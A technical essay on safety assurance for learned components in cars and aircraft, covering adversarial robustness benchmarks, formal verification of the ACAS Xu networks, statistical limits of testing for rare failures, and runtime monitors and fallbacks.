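RobustBench is the standard comparison of defences. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a set of four methods. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. According to the National Academies committee, researchers had not pushed this figure much above 70 percent. That was still true in April 2026:

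| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in the ranking (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training means altering images to fool the network during training and teaching it the right answers for them. The best network in the ranking was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. An attacker can still make it fail on about 26 percent of the test images, compared with the 6 percent it gets wrong without an attack.

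*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97 percent with a different type of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but that result was not in the ranking in April 2026. With or without that result, the best figure has risen by only a few points from about 71 percent in 2023.

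These scores are also upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. One network scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but testers lowered that to 73.10 percent by adapting the attack to the network's defence. Another network's score fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent. A developer who reports that a model survived a standard attack has therefore not shown that it would survive a different one.

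Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The average loss was 7.9 percentage points for the 41 CIFAR-10 networks in the main ranking whose exact design had a published score with ordinary training, and 8.5 points for 30 networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The loss can be smaller. The leader on RobustBench is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network listed there, so the conclusion that a network can be robust or accurate but not both, for which Goodloe cites strong evidence, now looks too pessimistic. But the leader is also much larger and had far more training images, so its developers limited the loss partly by using more computing power.

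How much this matters for a car depends on the threat. An attacker who can alter the image between the camera and the network probably has easier ways to cause a crash. Stickers on real objects are more worrying because the attacker needs no access to the car. The National Academies committee notes that researchers have fooled vision systems with them. Even a network that is robust to tiny changes still needs tests in rain and with unfamiliar clothing, because these alter the pixels far more than the ranking allows.

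### What a proof involves

A CIFAR-10 image is very small, with only 3,072 colour values, but an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 in either direction can choose from about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of it. No test could try them all, so formal verification aims to cover them with a mathematical proof.

Engineers first choose a set of inputs D and write down which outputs they will permit. As Goodloe sets it out, they then want to show that

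∀x ∈ D: y = f(x) ⇒ φ(x, y)

The network's output y must satisfy the property φ for every input x in the set D. A program called a solver searches D for an input whose output violates φ. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that there is none, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

A network with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the engineers want to prove that y is never greater than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method shows only that y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two neurons are never active together. The solver can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, only the first neuron can be active and y = x, and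 if x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. If the engineers had asked whether y always stays below 0.8, the solver could have returned x = 0.9 as a counterexample.

Real solvers combine both steps. Rough ranges are quick to compute, and they are safe to rely on because they include every output the network can produce, along with some it can't. Splitting makes the answer exact, but each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. A solver is therefore practical only if it can rule out nearly all of them without examining each one.

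### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example of such proofs involves ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It normally looks up its advice in tables of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in roughly a thousandth of the space.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine. The chosen network scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. The system follows the option with the lowest score.

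Tests against every entry in the table leave out the states between the entries, where an aircraft will usually be. Proofs can cover those states too. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties. These are five of them:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks; the solver ran out of time on 4 |
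| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Refuted for nearly all of the 36 networks checked |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not choose "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
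| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises the same again or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the one network checked |

The refuted properties are as useful as the proofs. For the property in the second row, the solver found exact distances, angles and speeds at which a network rated "no turn needed" as the worst option, although the intruder was distant and slow. Engineers can look up the nearest entries in the table and decide whether the network is wrong or the property is too strict. If the network is wrong, they can retrain it with examples from that region.

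Even a complete set of proofs would not show that the system is safe. Each property in the table concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision usually takes several, given as both aircraft move. The proofs assume that the sensors report the right distance and speed. Solvers may also calculate with exact numbers, while the onboard computer rounds them. People choose which properties to check, so a network can pass every check and still behave dangerously in a way that no one thought to exclude.

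Goodloe nevertheless treats ACAS Xu as a model for what to build first. Engineers already know how to design a collision avoidance system by conventional means, so they can state precisely what a learned version must do. The same is true of a network that manages an aircraft's fuel with less computing power than existing software. Goodloe would concentrate on such applications rather than abandon precise specifications for the sake of speed.

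### Why camera images resist proof

For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" translates into limits on five numbers. "The image contains a pedestrian" can't be translated this way, because nobody can define a pedestrian by pixel values. If someone could, the car could use that definition to detect pedestrians and wouldn't need the network. Vidot and colleagues describe the same difficulty with runways, which engineers can't fully define in text or with models for every type of weather and sensor.

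Researchers therefore prove something more modest, called local robustness. They take one image x₀ and show that no small change alters the network's answer:

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

Here N(x) is the network's answer and δ is the largest permitted change. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it for every image. Testers have to check separately that N(x₀) is correct. The proof also covers only images close to the chosen one, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different pose.

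RobustBench includes one network, published in 2020, that its developers designed to make such proofs easier. They proved that it classifies 32.24 percent of the test images correctly whatever the attacker does within the permitted limits. Under AutoAttack it classified 32.64 percent correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The leader's true robust accuracy is far less certain, because its 73.71 percent is only an upper limit. But the provable network classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly, which is too few for driving a car.

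Goodloe hopes that mathematicians will eventually extract specifications from the data. Topological data analysis looks for features of a data set's overall shape that persist when noise is filtered out, and a specification might require a trained network to preserve those features. Goodloe calls this the best hope for large data sets but expects it to take a long time to reach industry.

### How far the methods had come by 2026

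Solvers have become much faster since Reluplex, which needed hours or days for some of its proofs. Researchers now compare them in an annual competition called VNN-COMP, where the best programs have settled all 186 of the standard ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each. The program α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition also includes image networks with millions of weights, but most of the questions about them concern very small changes to individual images.

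Despite this progress, the two obstacles that the National Academies committee identified in 2025 remain. The proofs cover only highly restricted changes, and the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. Faster solvers help with scale, but they don't provide the mathematical definition of a pedestrian that a proof about detecting pedestrians would need.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report the FAA published in June 2026, assesses current methods of verification and validation along with newer approaches, including safeguards that act during flight. It concludes that learned components could transform aviation, but that safety assurance and certification must advance significantly before these components can be used safely. It calls for better ways of managing uncertainty in the models, new standards and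 certification processes specific to AI, and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its conclusions don't reflect the latest solvers, but they strongly suggest that the methods available when it ended were not enough for approval.

In a second report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues show what else an applicant would need. They study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers accordingly. For the research, they place the system at level A, the level for catastrophic failures.

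Paul and colleagues argue that analysing such a network in isolation is not enough. Suppose tests show that its estimate of the sideways distance is wrong by more than two metres in one image out of 1,000. These errors could be harmless if they are brief and the autopilot smooths them out, or catastrophic if they all occur on wet runways at high speed and last for several seconds. To tell which, the applicant has to trace the errors through the autopilot to the aircraft's movement, and compare that movement with the hazards in the safety analysis.

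## How much testing can show about rare failures

If an applicant flies a complete system with a learned component for 1,000 hours and nothing goes wrong, those hours are far too few to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### The 3/T limit

Assume that failures arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

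When λT is 3, the probability of no failures in T hours is about 0.05. A system with a failure rate above 3/T would have less than a 5 percent chance of running that long without a failure, so 3/T is called the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate. For 1,000 hours without a failure, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one failure in 333 hours. This rate is three million times the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

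| Failure rate per hour to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These times assume a test with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the test has to be nearly 60 percent longer to support the same claim. A system that only just meets the limit will probably fail the test, because with a true rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour it has a 5 percent chance of running 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 1/28 of the limit.

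The same rule applies to images. If a network detects every wheelchair user in 3,000 independent test images, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1 percent. But a camera that takes ten images a second produces 3,000 in five minutes. If those images show only 30 people, they are closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound is closer to 10 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) raises the same doubt about whether successive miles driven by an automated car are independent.

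### Two papers from 1993

Engineers knew about this problem long before neural networks reached cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They then examined two ways of reducing the testing needed.

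One approach was to extrapolate from debugging. Programs usually fail less often as programmers remove bugs, so a curve fitted to the early improvement might predict the final failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 fixes, but even if the curve holds that far, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

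The other approach was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, that is a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers can't establish independence by running the versions for longer either, because if joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably reveal none.

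Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts out with no knowledge of the rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

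t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failing, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether a development method's good record could make up for the limits of testing. If all n earlier products met their targets, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the next product will meet its target with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. They found that combining such a record with test results helps, but not dramatically.

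Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from running very many copies, so a regulator who has to decide before the first copy goes into service wouldn't have it.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, both unappealing. Developers could accept a weaker reliability requirement, or they could give up on showing by experiment that the software meets the original one. Developers of conventional aviation software in effect take the second option and rely on development assurance, which is harder to provide for a learned component.

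### What driving can show

Testing is more promising for cars, because fleets can be large and human drivers set a less demanding standard than 10⁻⁹ per hour. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reuses their figures, starting from a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

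Showing that the cars have 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, or 227 years for the same fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths on average, and the safer cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by about 6.6 through chance alone, so a difference of 11 is barely enough for 95 percent confidence.

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles on public roads by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. In July 2025 Waymo announced that its cars had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so even this distance is too short to show whether the cars kill fewer people.

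Testing can settle questions about more common events. Suppose human drivers injure somebody once every million miles. By the same calculation, about 54 million miles would be enough to show a 20 percent improvement, and about 5 million to show that the rate had halved. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this needs a separate argument, because a car might avoid many slow collisions and still handle the rare fast ones badly.

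### Starting from a prior belief

Developers usually have some reason to think a car is safe before it goes on the road, and the 3/T rule leaves that reason out. Bayesian statistics can include it, but only if somebody states a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so part of the prior has to be made up, and when there are few or no failures, the made-up part can determine the result.

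Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The developers commit to one main statement: with probability θ, the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. They also set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since no car can be perfect. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the result. After n miles without a death, that confidence is approximately

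θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

where p is the rate that the developers want to rule out. In this worst case, the car either just meets its goal or is very slightly worse than p, where a bad car is hardest to expose. For 95 percent confidence, the developers need

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Suppose the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Developers who are 90 percent sure before testing that they have met it need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the classical figure. If they are only 10 percent sure, they need 476 million. Once people have died, the method can also require far more miles than the classical calculation. To show a 20 percent improvement on the human rate after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles even if developers started out 90 percent sure, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

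So most of the saving depends on whether the 90 percent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is plausible, but then much of the case for the car rests on those subsystems rather than on the network.

Even 90 percent confidence leaves a lot of room for harm. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a set of slides, Strigini imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but that the other 10 percent have a risk of 10⁻². Somebody who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of up to

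0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the safety analysis is wrong. Strigini proposes adding a weaker backup claim that holds even if the main one fails. If the engineers can show that the risk is at most 10⁻⁴ in any case, the total risk falls to about 10⁻⁵. Accident-free flights also reduce the total, because they soon provide evidence that the worst possible accident rates are unlikely.

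Conservative methods can overestimate safety if the records are poor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, a deliberately cautious analysis can still be dangerously optimistic. Even with better logs, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, so analysts have to reconstruct it in a simulation, which may be wrong.

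### Estimating reliability region by region

A single failure rate also doesn't show which kinds of input the component fails on. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that combines evidence of how often each kind of input will occur in use with evidence of how often the component errs when an input varies slightly. In simplified form, the analyst divides the inputs into regions, multiplies each region's error rate by its share of use and adds up the results, much as in the formula for uncaught errors.

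Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 100 on rainy nights. If 2 percent of encounters happen on rainy nights, its overall miss rate is about 0.03 percent. In a wetter city where the share is 10 percent, the rate is about 0.11 percent. The developers can calculate the new rate without repeating all their tests if rain is the only thing that changes.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies a similar idea to field data, which developers can collect in "shadow mode", where the network runs in a car but doesn't control it. The method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as every combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. It keeps a separate estimate and measure of uncertainty for each. If a situation has hardly any data, its high uncertainty stays visible, whereas a pooled average would hide it.

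Dividing the trials among situations weakens what testers can claim about each one, though. If they spread 8,000 error-free trials evenly over eight situations, they can claim only that the error rate in each is at most 3/1,000. If they instead pool the trials, and the mix matches real use, they can claim an overall rate of at most 3/8,000. Herd and colleagues also assume that the error rate is roughly constant within each situation, which is unlikely if the situations are defined too broadly.

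### Sampling failures on purpose

Testers using a simulator don't have to wait for bad luck. They can generate dangerous cases far more often than they occur in reality, then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n simulated cases drawn from q,

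P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ)

Suppose one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians happens in fog. The testers simulate 1,000 encounters, half of them in fog, and the network misses 50 people in fog and nobody in clear air. They weight each foggy case by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 10⁻⁴. A thousand encounters in realistic proportions would have included about one in fog and probably no misses.

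But the 500 clear cases show only that the miss rate in clear air is below 0.6 percent. Since nearly all encounters happen in clear air, the overall rate could be about 60 times the estimate. Reweighting reduces the testing needed only if the testers have concentrated on the conditions where failures occur.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues automated the search. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. A flight simulator produced the images, and the tests varied the angle of approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A test counted as a failure if the network did not detect the runway.

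Their program fits a simpler model to predict where the network fails, as does the search for hard cases that Dietterich describes. In each round it picks three new cases: one where the model is very uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region where failures are likely in use. After 333 rounds, the program had tried 999 cases and found 571 failures. The final model then predicted success or failure at each point on a fine grid, and Moss and colleagues weighted these predictions by how likely each point was in use, which gave an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in 999 cases.

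Moss and colleagues, some of whom worked at the aviation company that funded the study, reported that the method was supplementing the certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They also tested it on invented problems with known answers. In one, its error was under 1 percent after 999 cases, while ordinary sampling produced no estimate after about 250,000.

The runway result is less certain, because nobody knows the true answer. It is based on two factors and leaves out weather, time of day and differences between runways. It also depends heavily on the assumed pattern of use. Moss and colleagues assumed that approach angles centre on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the standard deviation were really 0.7, approaches steeper than 5 degrees would be almost 70 times as common, and any failures there would count for almost 70 times as much. They recommend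 learning these patterns from flight data. They also suggest checking the simulator by flying some of the safe cases in a real aircraft, but this would leave the dangerous cases unchecked.

### Why the count restarts

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but a learned component rarely does. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a month needs 55 months to cover 275 million, and its developers may retrain the network every few weeks. Strictly speaking, miles driven before a retraining don't count toward the total for the new network.

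Developers will object that the new version is almost certainly better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this belief is worth. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to meet the target under the stronger prior:

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
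| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch because the calculation for the new version starts from a weaker assumption. The old version's calculation began with 90 percent confidence that it met a very demanding goal, while the new version's assumes only an 80 percent chance that it is no worse than its predecessor. Developers who can justify the original confidence for the new version too could assess it from scratch and need fewer miles, but they would have to make that argument again after retraining.

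The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to another city. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that a test predicts performance in use only if its cases represent that use. A million miles on dry motorways are therefore poor evidence about city streets in the rain. Simulated miles have the same weakness. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times the distance in the calculation for deaths, but those miles are evidence about real driving only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the road.

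A partial answer is to increase exposure gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which a small fleet operates first, and each period of safe operation supports a claim about the next period, which involves somewhat more exposure. This limits how many people a bad system can hurt before anyone notices, though the first passengers still travel with little statistical evidence that the system is safe.

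### Asking less of the learned component

None of these methods makes a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour testable for a frequently retrained network, but developers can reduce the reliability they have to demonstrate by testing. Some uses require less reliability from the start. Zhao and colleagues give the example of farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas, where a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With a strong prior, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would be enough to support that limit.

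If the limit on the whole system's failure rate is fixed, other parts of the system have to catch more of the network's errors. Suppose an aircraft function is allowed one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours, and independent safeguards catch all but one in 100,000 of the network's dangerous errors. The network can then be allowed one such error in 10,000 hours. Testers can show that it meets this limit with 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous error, which ten units running continuously would complete in about four months.

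Justifying the figure for the safeguards by testing alone would require them to catch 300,000 dangerous errors without missing one. A simple safeguard without machine learning is easier to justify, because conventional methods still work for it. But the calculation also multiplies two probabilities, as the one for the three-version programs did, and is valid only if the safeguards work as well during the network's errors as at other times. If one dangerous error in 1,000 happens in fog so thick that it disables the safeguards too, the system fails at least once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred times as often as the limit allows.

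## Monitors, fallbacks and limits during operation

A safeguard during operation needs a runtime monitor, which detects that the learned component may be wrong, and a fallback, which takes over in time to prevent harm. For example, a car might compare its camera's output with its radar's and slow down if they disagree.

### Leaving the domain and meeting the unfamiliar

A domain detector uses measurements such as position, speed, light and rainfall to determine whether the system is still inside its operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that most such detectors apply explicit rules, which engineers can verify and certify.

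The detector fails if the system can't reliably measure one of the conditions. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driver assistance system designed for motorways by day and in good weather. GPS can locate the car, but the system has to look for fog with a camera and a learned model, which makes mistakes of its own. Dario and colleagues had a similar problem with a network that finds runways. Their domain required clear daylight without fog or rain, but their images came without weather records, so the detector checked only the aircraft's position and angle and could not warn an aircraft that was flying into fog.

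Even on a clear day in an ordinary street, the car may meet something unlike its training data, such as a person carrying a canoe on their head. A detector for unfamiliar inputs takes the camera image, or the values the network computes from it, and scores how much they differ from the training data. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. SMIRK's autoencoder is one such detector. Dario and colleagues used a simpler one, which measures the brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values) of each image. It rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

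These detectors can fail because unfamiliar inputs aren't always the ones the network gets wrong. The network may detect the person with the canoe correctly, which makes the alarm unnecessary. It may also miss an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary street, and the detector will raise no alarm. Dario and colleagues therefore also tested a monitor that checks for signs of error inside the network. They recorded the values in the network's last layer whenever it found a runway correctly during training, sorted them into groups, and noted the range of each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection if its values lie outside all of these ranges.

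### Uncertainty and plausibility

The system can also reject a network's answer when the uncertainty is too high, as measured by the network's confidence score or by disagreement between several networks. For example, if four of five networks place a pedestrian on the kerb and one places her in the road, the car treats her position as unknown. This check fails if all five are confidently wrong, which is quite likely if they learned from the same incomplete set of images.

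The National Academies committee wants systems to have more than a yes-or-no response to uncertainty. If the network can't identify an object 100 m ahead from the camera image, the car can slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, until the network recognises it. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin. A component that predicts where a pedestrian will go can output a set of likely places. If the set includes the pedestrian's actual location 99 percent of the time, the car can plan a path that avoids every place in the set.

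A plausibility check tests the component's output against a physical rule or a reading from a second sensor, then accepts or rejects it. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* gives the example of a drone flying too high to meet birds. If its vision system detects a bird, the drone can use its altimeter, a conventional instrument, to reject the detection. Similarly, a car can reject the detection of a pedestrian who seems to have moved 10 m between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, since that would require a speed of 360 km/h.

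A monitor can check a model's outputs against physical rules, but the rules must be true. A rule that birds never fly as high as airliners would be wrong, for example, because some vultures do. A bigger limitation is that physical rules reject only impossible outputs. An empty road is always possible, so these rules rarely catch a pedestrian the model has missed.

A second sensor is more useful here because the car can slow down if the radar detects an object where the camera network reports an empty road. But radar gets a much weaker reflection from a person than from a car, and people are hard to distinguish from other small objects on radar. A second camera network is a poor substitute because, as Serban notes, only neural networks perform well at recognising objects, and algorithms built in the same way have the same weaknesses.

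### Overriding the learned controller

In an override architecture, the learned controller operates the system until the system approaches a dangerous state. A monitor then switches control to simpler software that engineers have already verified. The monitor measures the state of the system, such as a car's speed and distance from an obstacle, and selects the controller for the next fraction of a second. Engineers also call this arrangement run-time assurance or a safety bag.

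*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) lists three things that developers must show if no separate safety system exists. The monitor must notice that the system has left its set limits and switch to a simple controller before the state becomes unsafe. The simple controller must be able to avoid danger from that point on. It must be impossible for the monitor or the learned component to make the simple controller fail.

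A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react and switch to the fallback, the car travels another 4 m, so the switch must begin while the obstacle is at least 18 m away. If a child runs out 15 m ahead, no controller can stop the car in time, and the car should already have been driving more slowly past the parked cars. A chemical plant whose temperature takes minutes to rise is much easier to protect, because the monitor can let the learned controller run for longer before switching.

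The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If its distance measurements come from the same camera network, the simple controller will not brake for a pedestrian the network has missed, however well engineers have verified the controller.

### How much risk remains

Let p be the learned component's error rate, d the share of its errors that the monitor detects, and f the share of those detections that the fallback handles. A share d·f of the errors is both detected and handled, so the rate of errors that remain is

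p(1 − d·f)

The earlier formula for uncaught errors combined detection and response in one number. If the component errs once in 1,000 uses, the monitor detects 99 percent of errors, and the fallback always works, the rate of uncaught errors is 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 uses.

This assumes that the monitor is equally good at detecting every error. But low sun can dazzle the camera so that the network misses a pedestrian and the monitor, which uses the same image, sees nothing wrong. Suppose a tenth of all errors share a cause with the monitor's own failures in this way, and the monitor catches only 10 percent of those:

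| Errors | Rate | Share detected | Rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared cause | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 10⁻³ | 90.1% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The remaining rate is now about 10⁻⁴, ten times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from errors with a shared cause. Raising detection of the other errors from 99 to 99.9 percent would reduce the total by only 8 percent. Adding a monitor that sunlight doesn't affect, such as radar, would be better. Burton likewise tells analysts to look for factors that make a safety measure less effective.

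A weak fallback raises the risk as much as shared causes do. If it handles only 90 percent of detections, a risk of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ remains even without shared causes. The formula also leaves out false alarms and any harm the fallback causes, so developers have to account for those separately.

### Detection and false-alarm rates in recent studies

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for monitors, which Dario and colleagues applied in simplified form. Safety gain is the share of all images in which the monitor rejects a wrong answer. Residual hazard is the share in which it accepts a wrong answer, and availability cost is the share in which it rejects a right one. If the model is wrong on a share p of images and the monitor rejects a share d of those wrong answers, safety gain is p·d and residual hazard is p(1 − d).

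Dario and colleagues tested a small version of the YOLOv5 detector on 2,212 synthetic images showing 79 runways that were not in its training data. They applied a strict standard, under which a box that overlapped the runway too loosely counted as an error, and the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
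|---|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all the images. Rejecting 41 percent at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that passed all three monitors, not much better than its error rate of 20.2 percent on all the images.

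The monitor of internal values did best, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting about 11 percent of the images. The other two monitors were barely better than chance on this test, although a domain detector also helps keep an aircraft within the conditions engineers have tested. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

Degrading the images showed that the network and its monitor can fail for the same reason. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and the monitor of its internal values caught only 6 percent of those errors because the noise had distorted those values too. The separate check on image properties such as brightness and edges caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, which may be acceptable if such noise is rare. Although this check was independent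 of the network, it caught only about 16 percent of the errors under a medium amount of one kind of blur.

Missed pedestrians are especially hard for monitors to catch. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs on ordinary photographs. The detectors rated a photograph in which the network had missed a person as more suspicious than one in which it hadn't only 52 to 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. This makes sense, because a half-hidden person in a crowd is hard to detect but not unfamiliar.

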